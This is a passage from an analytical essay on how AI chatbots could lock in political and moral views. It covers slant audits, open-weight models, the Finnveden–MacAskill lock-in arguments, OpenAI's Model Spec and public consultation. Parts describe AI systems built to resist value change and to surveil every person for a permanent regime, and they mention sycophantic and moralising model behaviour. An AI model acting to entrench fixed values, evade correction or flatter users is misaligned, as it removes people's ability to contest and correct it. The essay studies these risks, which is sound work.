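The method detects changes of any kind, and most changes to a chatbot have nothing to do with ideology. Even a spelling mistake in the system prompt can trigger an alarm. Companies update their models often, so an auditor would get many alarms and have to examine the answers each time to see whether their political leaning had changed. Kröger and Barkett suggest comparing the answers with the positions of political parties. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. An auditor who checked 20 topics every week at the 5% threshold would expect about one false alarm a week even if the company changed nothing.

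A model slanted since its release would never trigger the alarm, because the method has no earlier answers to compare. Kröger and Barkett also tested only changes to the system prompt, so we don't know how well the method would detect retraining. It is best suited to sudden, unannounced edits like Grok's. To find a slant that was there from the start, auditors need to compare several models on the same questions. Ball and Hackemann call for standard tests of this sort that cover politics worldwide, because most existing ones look only at Chinese censorship or at left and right within one country.

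### Whether safety training imposes a worldview

If censors and safety teams use the same methods, one can reasonably ask whether safety training also imposes values. The LessWrong critic who asked OpenAI to account for the harms of "cultural imperialism" gave the example of the Amish, who shun members for unrepentant gay sex. The critic benefits from legal same-sex marriage in the United States, but did not think this required intolerance of communities with different rules. One community's bias would matter little if every community had its own model, as most have their own library. The critic instead expected a few global models, because large-scale software is cheaper to provide. Rival countries and companies would then have a reason to race to spread their own values, and might take less care over safety.

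One commenter objected that most people can't afford to move to a more tolerant society. This is a good objection because a model that defers to a community's rules may fail the members who most need to hear another view.

The usual reply to the critic is that every model has defaults. A developer who does no safety training leaves in place whatever slant the model learned from the web, and even refusing to answer is a particular way of handling a question. Ball and Hackemann also doubt that any model could be completely neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality means.

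The reply that every model has defaults is a sound answer to anyone who wants developers to impose nothing at all. But China's regulator could say the same just as truthfully, so the reply doesn't justify any particular default or establish that billions of people should share it.

Ball and Hackemann therefore need another way to separate misuse from legitimate safety work. They count control of a model as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge their decisions. The human rights test clearly rules out hiding the Tiananmen massacre and allows refusing to help a bomber. It is less clear on whether a model should assume that a couple getting married are a man and a woman. The second test covers secret changes by an owner but might also cover many ordinary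 commercial decisions, since companies seldom explain their defaults and usually benefit from them.

Ball and Hackemann also consider the libertarian view that developers should stop adding safeguards to models. People don't expect a word processor to check documents for dangerous ideas, and prompts that defeat a model's safeguards can help people get round censorship, as virtual private networks do. Ball and Hackemann reject this view because models without safeguards could help criminals and endanger vulnerable users. Their case is strongest when users ask for practical help with violence. On contested moral questions, a default is easier to defend when users know about it, can change it and can go to another provider. Companies that publish their rules for such topics at least partly inform users of the default.

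### Competition and open-weight models

Users who object to one model's views can go elsewhere only if other models differ. Ball and Hackemann point out that a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, make the models others depend on, and so choose the defaults for everyone. They propose protecting competition, increasing outside scrutiny of models, and raising awareness among users and researchers. They compare models to newspapers, which are never perfectly neutral but together can give readers a range of views.

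Competition is a better check on owners than on governments. Someone who distrusts Musk can stop using Grok, but a government that sets conditions for every model in its market can influence all the competitors at once. Most of the main suppliers are in two countries, which gives those countries' governments unusual power to do this. Competing models may also share a slant that nobody ordered. That would fit Hewitt and colleagues' tentative finding that six companies' models influenced opinion in similar ways.

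Open-weight models offer some protection against both owners and governments. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't secretly change their copies, and a government would struggle to recall them all. Anyone with the skill and computing power can write a new system prompt or train the model further to remove refusals. Restoring knowledge that the pretraining text left out is harder, though they could give the model documents on the missing subject. Releasing the weights also makes a slant easier to study. Bladon and Bent could trace Qwen's preference for China to post-training because Alibaba had released versions of the model from before and after that stage.

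Published parameters reveal much less about the text a model learned from. American purchasing rules partly reflect this difference. Vought exempted models with free, open-source licences from his requirements, although he still asked agencies to check them. Under the GSA's clause, contractors need not pass its rules on foreign control down to the suppliers of models whose code and training data are published. This exception does not cover models for which only the parameters are published.

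Open-weight models can also help a censor. A government that could not afford to train a model from scratch can adapt a published one to its own ideology and require schools to use it. Critics can adapt the same model to opposing views, but Ball and Hackemann note that people who modify existing models usually have fewer resources and reach fewer users than the original developers. Most people will use whatever version a company or public institution runs for them, with that operator's instructions and filters. An open-weight alternative helps them only if someone they trust has made it easy to use and they have a reason to look for it.

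## What would make the result permanent

A slanted chatbot, a feedback loop and a determined government can each make a belief hard to displace, but none of them is sure to last. Users may stop trusting the chatbot, a developer may train the next one on different text, and governments lose power. Anyone arguing that the result would be permanent has to explain what would prevent all of these changes indefinitely.

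### Institutions that could last a million years

The most detailed attempt to explain what would make lock-in permanent is *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), first circulated in 2022. They argue that AGI, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this would be technically possible, but say much less about whether anybody would do it.

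They count a feature of the future as locked in once most of the uncertainty about it has gone. This is broader than the sense of lock-in that fits OpenAI's warning, since even human extinction qualifies. They avoid defining lock-in as the inability to change, because they would then have to specify who could make a change. That is often difficult, for instance when people have designed AI systems to dislike certain changes.

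According to the argument, an AI system could preserve an institution's values in more detail than writing can. Writing records only a little of what its author thought, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about technologies they never imagined. An AI system that had learned the institution's values could answer such questions, and the institution could store it as a file and run it whenever a new case arose. Keeping several copies would protect the file from errors. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping between inspections, and engineers then correct every copy to match the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and with five, about 0.001%. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far enough apart that no single earthquake could destroy them all.

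An exact record of values has no effect unless somebody acts on it faithfully. Human officials have ambitions of their own, grow old, and hand over to successors who disagree with them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could replace these officials with AI systems that share its goals. They admit that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably, but they think the institution would face an easier version of the problem than today's developers do. Its systems would need to be only about as capable as people, and without competitors it could use slow and expensive methods to check them.

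The systems would have to keep learning about the world, and learning might alter their values in ways that error correction doesn't prevent. The institution could therefore reset them regularly to a tested state. For a difficult decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, give each one the evidence in a different order, and see whether they agreed. If some argument kept changing the copies' values, the institution could keep it away from them. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technology. Even incoherent values could then survive, because nobody would get far enough to discover the incoherence. This part of the argument comes closest to OpenAI's fear of foreclosing "reflection, and improvement".

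Finally, the institution must have no rival able to displace it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, and they review what has ended past regimes. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and loyal AI systems wouldn't join a coup. They wouldn't age either, though this may matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer.

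To show that control is affordable, they imagine one AI system watching each person. They estimate that renting roughly a human brain's worth of computing power in 2022 cost $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year. For eight billion people, that would be about $700 trillion a year, some seven times the world's economic output. They estimate that the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so ten years later the same surveillance might cost between about $2 trillion and $117 trillion a year. They also expect AGI to make the world much richer and think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

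Such an institution would have little reason to censor anybody, because its opponents could do nothing about it. OpenAI's warning suggests a different danger, that people could still change their society but no longer think of alternatives. Contestation ends in both cases, even if people under the institution remain free to object.

Very little of this describes GPT-4. OpenAI could copy the model's parameters exactly, but an archived copy has no influence unless people keep using it. GPT-4 could not run a government or supervise many other AI systems. Later models are much more capable, but capability alone doesn't bring dominance, because a company with the best model still has to obey courts and can lose its customers. Finnveden and colleagues describe one way that lock-in could become permanent, but they don't show that wide use of chatbots would lead to it.

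### From ten years to for ever

MacAskill extended the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He points out that rulers wouldn't need all the technology at the start. A world government might secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power shrinks. If the government has a 10% chance of falling in each term, however long the term, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten terms and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance halves each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the government has about an 81% chance of never falling. Each term must therefore be safer than the one before, as well as longer.

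Most of MacAskill's mechanisms depend on technology that doesn't exist. They include rulers who live indefinitely, people who can edit their own convictions, and settlements in other star systems that are much easier to defend than to attack. Choosing the values of whoever comes next is closer to present practice, since developers already try to choose the values of their models. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work in a similar way, and that it could stop once people can choose their successors' values. If AI systems came to make many of a society's decisions, and developers always trained new systems to share the existing values, those systems would no longer bring fresh views.

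MacAskill expects events this century to remove roughly a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about how good the long-term future will be. He thinks most of that reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his own judgement, not the result of a model.

### What rivals might do

Some people who take lock-in seriously have conceded that the case for it was thin. Before MacAskill's book appeared, Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this century may be the most important in history, wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that his own main discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy".

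The economist Robin Hanson made a more specific objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of the book. He argued that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can also last forever, but its values change too, and it "consistently rots". Hanson concluded that permanence requires a single power to take over the world and impose its values everywhere. He thought this could happen only if a single AI system suddenly became far more capable than everyone else, a scenario he has long doubted.

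Finnveden and colleagues answer the comparison with software by pointing out that much of the change in software comes from people updating it, which an institution could refuse to do. But an institution with competitors would be at a disadvantage if it refused, like a bank still running its 1980s software. Hanson's objection is therefore strong against such an institution, but much weaker if the institution has no rivals.

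The philosopher Eric Schliesser doubted that the rivals would disappear. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he pointed out that Finnveden and colleagues' conclusion applies if most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. He thought it utopian to expect great powers to agree to this under the stress of climate change. His doubt about the likelihood is fair, but Finnveden and colleagues offered the agreement only as a condition under which lock-in would be feasible. MacAskill's later essay suggests routes that need less agreement. One country could pull far ahead of the others as AI sped up its progress, or could lock in a constitution within its own borders. The first route needs the sort of rapid growth that Hanson doubts, and the second leaves other countries free to live differently, at least until one of them dominates.

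Schliesser also objected to MacAskill's comparison of AI with writing. MacAskill had argued that writing gave ideas influence for thousands of years and that AI could extend this to millions. Schliesser replied that writing also greatly increased the number of ideas in circulation, and that nothing inherent in technology makes values more alike. He thought institutions mattered more. MacAskill admires the variety of Chinese philosophy during the Hundred Schools of Thought, and Schliesser noted that historians also call that era the Warring States period, when no empire controlled all of China.

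In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi explains why competition could stop anyone from fixing values permanently. If a practice gives a state or company an advantage, others have to adopt it or lose ground, even if they would rather not. Assadi identifies three things that could restrain this competition: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a lasting advantage for defenders, which would let each power ignore the rest. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no world government forms, a 70% chance that coordination then fails too, and a 60% chance that defenders also gain no such advantage. The chance that all three are missing is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29%. If nothing else can restrain competition, the chance that it will shape the future instead of anybody's chosen values is at least 29%.

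That would prevent a permanent choice, but it wouldn't guarantee open debate. Assadi's main example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, and the larger farming groups tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over territory. If technology eventually stopped changing, the practices that competition favoured could last indefinitely too. AI companies competing for users could similarly settle on whatever answers kept people coming back, and a company that preferred to challenge its users might not survive.

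### A new leader every few weeks

The AI industry currently looks very different from an institution that keeps its systems unchanged for a million years. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into a Capabilities Index. The lead on this index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Open-weight models trailed by about four months, so people who want to build a model with different views can soon start from one nearly as capable as the best.

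This is good evidence against the idea that one model will stay on top for long. It is weaker evidence that views will change, because the index measures ability, not opinions, and a new leader may give the same answers as the last one to most political questions. Most people also don't change chatbots every time a new model takes the lead.

How much of a slant each new model inherits matters more. If each new leading model kept 80% of its predecessor's slant and otherwise started from neutral, only about 2% of the original slant would remain after 17 changes of leader. If each kept 99%, about 84% would remain. An inherited slant therefore outlasts this much turnover only if almost all of it survives each change. But if every model picks up the slant separately from a common source, it needn't fade, however often the lead changes.

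New models can express different views from earlier ones, particularly when their makers want them to. Bladon and Bent found that Qwen's preference for China appeared during post-training, and Buyl and colleagues found that models from two American companies favoured different political causes. But new models can also inherit old views from their training data. Ceron and colleagues found similar political stances in datasets that different teams had assembled. Visokay and colleagues found machine-written text across the web, and new models can pick up the tendencies of older ones from it.

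Models plausibly differ most on subjects their makers pay attention to and inherit more of their views from earlier models on the rest. If so, the views most likely to persist are the ones nobody argues about, since no company would think to correct them. A researcher could test for inheritance by training two otherwise identical models, one on web text from before 2022 and the other on recent text, and checking whether the second gave answers closer to those of earlier chatbots. The researcher would also have to account for real changes in public opinion between the two periods.

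### When several choices disappear together

Models can change every few weeks while the systems they all depend on stay the same. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, studied this problem in AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, for example by filtering posts or negotiating a price. They compared four older tools that were also presented as serving users: ad blockers, recommender systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters. For each tool, they asked who controlled the technology it ran on, the information it used and the goals it served.

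When ad blockers began, all three were open to challenge. Volunteers maintained EasyList, a public set of rules for recognising advertisements, and anyone who disagreed with it could copy and change it. Browsers let extensions inspect and cancel requests for content as they happened, so users could apply the rules.

In 2017 the Coalition for Better Ads, an industry group that Google helped found, published standards for unacceptable advertising. The group gave no formal role to consumer organisations or to the volunteers who maintained ad-blocking lists. From 2019 Chrome enforced the standards for all its users. That year Google also announced Manifest V3, a redesign that required extensions to submit a limited number of rules in advance and left the browser to apply them. Google did not ban any ad blockers. It cited security and speed as reasons for the redesign, and the speed argument had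 some merit, since about 90% of EasyList's blocking rules went unused in typical browsing.

Gamba and colleagues argue that the combination made the change hard to reverse. Someone who wanted to change what Chrome enforces would have to show that "acceptable advertising" is a value judgement and not a technical fact, find a body that would hear the challenge, and then get the browser changed. While one of the three choices remains open, people can use it to reopen the others. Firefox, for example, kept the older interface, so the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully there. But switching to Firefox doesn't change the rules for people who still use Chrome.

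The history of spam filters shows why people may not notice losing their say in how a system makes decisions. Early blocklists had fairly open criteria, which people debated in public. As spam became an industry, large email providers turned to software trained on data that only they held. Much less spam reached inboxes, but outsiders lost most of their organised ability to challenge the criteria. An accurate chatbot could have a similar effect. Because its answers would be better, users might not object when they could no longer find out or dispute how the company decided what counted as a good answer.

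Gamba and colleagues see the same pattern emerging in the Model Context Protocol, a set of rules for how AI agents communicate with outside services. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and later donated it to a foundation. Anyone can propose a change to the protocol, but the foundation's governing board consists of large technology companies, and organisations representing users have no formal standing. Even if a new model took the lead every seven weeks, that would not change a protocol rule that all the models use.

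These are cases of entrenchment, and the evidence comes from four histories in the United States and Europe. Gamba and colleagues say that some findings would count against their account, such as a case where all three kinds of choice had closed and people easily reopened them. The protocol also governs which tools an agent may use, not what it says about religion or taxes. The protocol bears on OpenAI's warning because challenging a prevailing view requires a way to reach an audience, and a dissenting model is much less useful if it can't reach the services and documents that people rely on.

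### Why a truth might need opponents

One reason not to lock in accepted beliefs is that it is hard to know which are true. John Stuart Mill used this reason in *On Liberty* (1859) to argue against silencing opinions. He also argued that even a true opinion needs to be challenged, because without opposition people forget the reasons for it and eventually lose much of its meaning, so that they hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". His main example was the Christians of his day, most of whom, he thought, sincerely professed the teachings of the New Testament but seldom let them guide their behaviour.

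A woman who asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism, and learns that they don't, may be in this position. Her belief is true, but if a confident friend disputes it, she can only reply that the chatbot said so, and she might well give it up. If Mill is right, a true belief that goes unchallenged can be less secure than it looks, and hers may last only as long as the chatbot keeps repeating it.

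Mill accepted that people would dispute fewer doctrines as knowledge grew, and thought this was mostly a benefit. He saw no need for opponents in mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. For other settled questions, he wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents, so that students would have to face the difficulties themselves. A chatbot could act as that substitute for anyone who asked, but it would not fully satisfy Mill, who insisted that people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them.

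### When entrenchment is good

Mill's argument is harder to accept for rules that protect people from serious harm. Few of us would want to debate the abolition of slavery again every generation just to remember why we support it. The people whose freedom was being debated would be harmed most, and there would always be some risk that they lost that freedom. For the same reason, many constitutions require more than an ordinary majority to remove rights.

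MacAskill accepts that a society has to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the "lock-in paradox" in a passage that Hanson quotes. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that it might be good to have an institution that could be changed only by a few approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

A rule can be entrenched while people remain free to debate the belief behind it. The United States Constitution bans slavery, but anyone there may read the old defences of slavery, and students who do so learn why those arguments were wrong. A chatbot that refused to explain those defences would not strengthen the ban, and its users would understand less well why the ban exists.

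The same Constitution also shows the danger of entrenching the wrong rule. MacAskill says its framers may have made their liberal values last for an extremely long time. But they also barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that clause until then. Many of them regarded this as a necessary compromise. Because the clause had an end date, Congress was able to ban the trade, and did so as soon as it could. Some of the framers would probably have wanted to enforce the clause for ever if incorruptible officials had made that possible.

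Entrenchment is easiest to defend when it protects people's ability to object, through free speech, elections and fair trials, because a society that keeps these can still correct its other mistakes. Even then, somebody has to enforce the protection. MacAskill's suggestions include international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson replied that a central power strong enough to regulate competition between nations could itself cause lock-in, and that MacAskill had not considered this risk. An entrenched mistake is more worrying under a world authority than in a single country, because nobody would be left outside to show that an alternative works.

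### Standards of truth for AI

Rules that require AI to be truthful raise the same problem and apply more directly to chatbots. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a contemporary system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Under their proposal, some bodies would certify systems as truthful before people used them, and others would rule on disputed statements afterwards. The truth-seeking principle in the US government's purchasing rules is a much looser standard of this kind.

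Evans and colleagues saw large benefits in this, since people who can't tell true statements from false ones have to distrust both. But they also warned that an official judge of truth could lead to a gradual "ossification of human beliefs", either because a political group captured it or by accident. They describe how an early mistake could last. A government might appoint sympathetic judges who make a biased ruling on a politicised question, and later judges then follow the precedent. If the body also makes decisions with the help of AI systems that it chose because they passed its own earlier tests, those systems will tend to repeat the mistake. This feedback loop could continue even if the public never believed the ruling.

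To reduce the danger, Evans and colleagues suggest that AI systems should be free to express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat. A chatbot could tell its user that the official body would probably consider a claim false, and explain why the claim should be reconsidered. In the early 1980s, when most doctors disagreed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, this would have let a chatbot present the case that they do. The safeguard works only if companies let their models express such opinions. A company that risks a penalty for a false statement, and gains nothing from an unpopular true one, has a reason to make its model avoid disputed claims.

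Evans and colleagues also recommend that rulings rest more on outside evidence than on precedent, and that the rules not spread to human speech. They think several bodies might be safer than one, though they recognise that this gives political groups more targets. If five bodies each have an independent 10% chance of capture, there is a 41% chance that at least one is captured but only a 0.001% chance that all five are. Having five bodies therefore protects open debate if a claim needs approval from only one of them, but it is more dangerous than having one if any of them can ban a claim.

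## What developers have done about it

In February 2023, a month before its warning about lock-in, OpenAI published two plans on who should decide how a model behaves. They mainly address the first two steps of the argument, that a model favours some views and that many people get the same answer.

### The plans of February 2023

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI proposed that society agree on "extremely wide bounds" for how people may use AI and give individual users a lot of discretion within them. The default settings of its products would probably be quite constrained at first, but users could easily change them. The company hoped the world's institutions would eventually agree on the bounds, and planned to experiment with outside input in the meantime.

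In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (16 February 2023), OpenAI promised to improve the default behaviour, let users define their AI's values within limits, and seek public input on both the defaults and the limits.

Better defaults would reduce the slant itself. In its guidelines, OpenAI told the reviewers who rate possible answers during training not to favour any political group. It published some of these guidelines and described any bias that emerged anyway as "bugs, not features". This makes its intentions clear, but two reviewers can follow the guidelines faithfully and still disagree. For example, OpenAI told reviewers to avoid taking a position on controversial topics, but each reviewer must decide which topics are controversial. A reviewer who considers a question settled will reward a firm answer to it.

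Letting users choose their AI's values would make answers less uniform. OpenAI wrote that trying to build "a single, monolithic AI system" would break its commitment to avoid concentrating power. But if only 5% of users changed the default, the other 95% would still share it. People who know little about a subject are especially likely to keep the default, since they have no view of their own to replace it with.

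OpenAI also recognised the opposite danger, that customisation taken to the extreme could produce sycophantic systems that mindlessly amplify what people already believe. Customisation could therefore increase the variety of views among users while making each user less likely to reflect on their own.

Neither plan includes a way to keep a model's influence on its users out of later training. OpenAI called user feedback invaluable for improving its systems, and *Planning for AGI and beyond* recommended "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". OpenAI sensibly meant learning from problems that appear in use, but feedback can include users' opinions as well as their complaints.

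### Written rules

In 2024 OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's account of how the document works, explains that every rule and instruction has a level of authority. When two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

| Kind of rule | What can override it | Example |
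|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Nothing that a user, or a business building on the model, can write | Refusing to help make a bomb |
| User-level default | An explicit instruction | Being truthful and objective |
| Guideline-level default | An explicit instruction, or cues in the conversation | Tone and style |

The user-level defaults matter most for ideology. OpenAI does not want a model's factual stance to "quietly drift based on vibes", so a user who wants a one-sided answer has to ask for it. A model would break this rule if it changed its position on immigration because the user wrote "illegal" instead of "undocumented", as the models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues studied sometimes did. Those models also tended to accept assumptions built into a question. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*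 (2026).

Other rules concern the third step, in which answers change beliefs. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) that its models should not steer users with an agenda and should leave them to make their own decisions. The same version of the spec prohibited models from facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views. These rules prohibit much of what the chatbots in the persuasion experiments did, but they do less about ordinary answers, which can influence people without any agenda.

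OpenAI also tries to stop its models from moralising. In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first asks the user to justify the business ethically. This keeps one company's moral views out of many conversations. It also means a user who has never thought about the ethics of selling tobacco won't hear about it from the model unless she asks.

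On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision added guidance on memory, personalisation and human oversight, and dropped most of the detailed style guidance, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's announcements.

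General values can guide a model in situations that nobody foresaw, but they are harder to dispute than specific rules. OpenAI itself had made this point in March. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, it argued, people would have no way to debate which requests a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions. If the aim is to let people dispute how a model behaves, this is a good argument for detailed rules, because people can object to a rule only if they know what it is.

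Anthropic took a different approach with a method called Constitutional AI. Its engineers wrote a list of principles, and a model, instead of human raters, judged which answers followed them. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, quotes some of the principles, including one against choosing answers that are "toxic, racist, or sexist". (The list is older than the constitution that Anthropic published in 2026.)

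When a model replaces raters, fewer of the raters' own views enter training, including any they picked up from chatbots. But the model's own training then determines what counts as "toxic" in a particular case. If developers use the newly trained model to judge its successor, one interpretation of the word could pass through several generations of models without any public involvement. People who read the written principle can't easily see how the model applies it.

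### Who can overrule the rules

The Model Spec's levels of authority limit users and businesses, but not OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that whoever controls the platform level could change the other rules and direct the system towards any objective.

OpenAI has made public commitments that partly address this. It promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. An edit like the one that made Grok bring up "white genocide" would break that promise if someone at OpenAI made it on purpose. OpenAI has also said it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. This matters because a company that trained its model to keep people talking would have a reason to make it agree with them.

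The promise about objectivity does not cover products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. It concerns system messages, but a slant can also come from training data or raters. OpenAI can also rewrite the promise. Anyone at the company may propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Still, because the promise is published, employees and journalists can cite it if the company breaks it.

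OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, partly because anyone who wants to change published rules has to do so openly. But OpenAI writes and interprets the rules itself and approves any amendments. In many countries, a court can overrule a government that breaks the constitution, and the government cannot amend it alone.

The company revises its written rules often, so they are far from locked in. It published new versions in February and October 2025 and in August and October 2026, and it usually writes the rules to describe behaviour no more than three months ahead of what its models currently do. But a slant that nobody at the company recognises could survive every revision.

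### Testing whether models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead it to wrong ones elsewhere. In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios that tests as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. Newer models complied more often. OpenAI thinks most of this improvement is real, but notes that it judged older models partly by rules written after their release.

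In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also published tests of their models' political balance. These tests address the first step of the argument, but a model could pass them and still give everyone the same answer. Suppose 100 people ask whether their city should limit rents, and each receives the same fair summary of the case for and against. An evaluator who marked the answers one at a time could give them all full marks. Yet if the summary left out a third option, such as building public housing, none of the 100 people would hear of it from the model. Peter and colleagues found this kind of gap when they pooled many answers about climate change, where alternative economic systems were almost absent.

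Rebecca Johnson, who led the study of how GPT-3 altered values in its summaries, criticises evaluations that reduce people's varied judgements to one number. Her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), gives as one example the "win rate" that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT, an earlier model. OpenAI used the same measure for GPT-4, reporting that labellers preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3.5 model on 70.2% of prompts. The labellers were judging what the user would have wanted, but the figure does not show whether they judged correctly for users whose values differed from their own.

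Johnson proposes comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers. She developed her World Values Benchmark mainly during an internship at Google. She took questions from the World Values Survey and wrote several versions of each. She then calculated how likely the model was to give each possible answer, averaged these probabilities across the versions, and corrected for the model's tendency to favour certain options whatever the question. Finally, she compared the probabilities with the survey answers from different countries.

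Her results include the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose 60% of a population holds view A and 40% holds view B. A model that gives the two views equally often has a divergence from the population of about 0.02. A model that gives A in 98.9% of its answers, as in the earlier example of preference training, has a divergence of about 1.1. The second model is much further from the public because it almost never gives B, which a test that recorded only each model's most common answer would not show.

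Johnson tested PaLM, a Google model from 2022. Its answers on whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. This is a reason not to assume that every Western model is socially liberal on every question, though PaLM is too old to tell us much about current models.

Matching the public's answers would be a poor goal for many questions. If 30% of people believed a false claim about a medicine, a perfectly matched model would repeat the claim to 30% of those who asked. On moral questions, someone would have to choose which population to match. Each user would still hear only one view, without knowing that the model gave other people a different one. The measure is therefore more useful for detecting that views have disappeared than for deciding how a model should answer.

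### Asking the public

At the end of the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI called for research into ways for the public to take a broader part in deciding what counts as "optimal" behaviour for a model. The quotation marks are warranted because users and the company may want different things. In a footnote on harmful content, OpenAI observed that "unwanted" can mean content that the user did not ask for or content that the company does not want to provide. Filtering the first kind serves the user, but filtering the second is harder for the company to justify.

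OpenAI's early consultations were small. In February 2023 it described its outside testers as a starting point and said it had recently begun asking the public about AI in education. Two years later, it reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had led to some changes in the Model Spec, though it admitted the studies did not yet reflect a broad range of perspectives. It has since run an exercise called collective alignment, and Anthropic has run one called Collective Constitutional AI.

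A random sample of a thousand people can be enough to learn how divided the public is. If 60% of the sample favour a rule, the true figure is usually within about three percentage points of that. Small minorities are harder to represent, since a group making up 1% of the population would have only about ten members in the sample. More importantly, whoever runs the exercise decides whom to invite and what to ask, and a random sample of one country's adults does not represent users elsewhere.

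The company also has to turn the participants' answers into a rule. If 60% of them prefer one default and the company adopts it, the other 40% will get an answer they did not choose, as they would if the company had decided alone. A consultation protects minorities better when the company asks participants which settings users should be able to change, because people who disagree about the right answer may still agree that others should be free to choose.

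Public input can also become part of the feedback loop, because regular users may prefer the current defaults partly out of habit. Organisers could check for this by comparing the answers of heavy users with those of similar people who rarely use chatbots. They could also let participants hear from people who disagree with them before voting, as in the deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues used as a standard.

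Some critics think that consultation doesn't change who makes the important decisions. Tim Boucher, in *Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave, Who Gets to Decide* (2023), noted that OpenAI had promised to spread access, benefits and influence widely, but not ownership. He compared influence to voting for a feature on a company's website, whereas an owner decides what to build, takes the profit, and can stop other people from using it. An essay in The New Atlantis questions Sam Altman's vision of society as a whole deciding what AI should do. It argues that political leaders are more likely to impose changes from above while companies gradually entrench AI in the economy.

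On the day of the October 2026 revision, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for people on its free and Go plans and for those who had not signed in, but left the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged, according to Releasebot. Less flattery is probably good for users' thinking, but OpenAI alone decided who would get it and could reverse the change on its own.

Boucher is right that influence and ownership are different, but changing a model's owner would not necessarily protect contestation. A government could own a model on the public's behalf and still use it to promote the ruling party. Contestation depends more on whether people who lose an argument about a default can reopen it later or set up an alternative.

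OpenAI has made this easier in one respect by publishing the Model Spec under terms that let anyone copy it and write a version with different defaults. Users could load the lists that volunteers maintained for ad blockers into their browsers and see the effect at once, but rewriting the Model Spec does not change ChatGPT. A group of dissenters would need to train an open-weight model on their version and then persuade people to use it.

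### What later system cards measure

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) opens with a scorecard that rates the model's risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and could keep developing it only if it scored high or below. The ratings come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company also followed for the *GPT-4.5 System Card*.

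This framework covers dangers from the capabilities of the most advanced models, but lock-in depends at least as much on how many people use a model and what they use it for. A mediocre model used in every school could meet the warning's conditions better than a brilliant one with few users, and capability tests would not detect this. The persuasion tests OpenAI called for in 2023 would cover part of the third step, but not the effects of years of use or the feedback loop.

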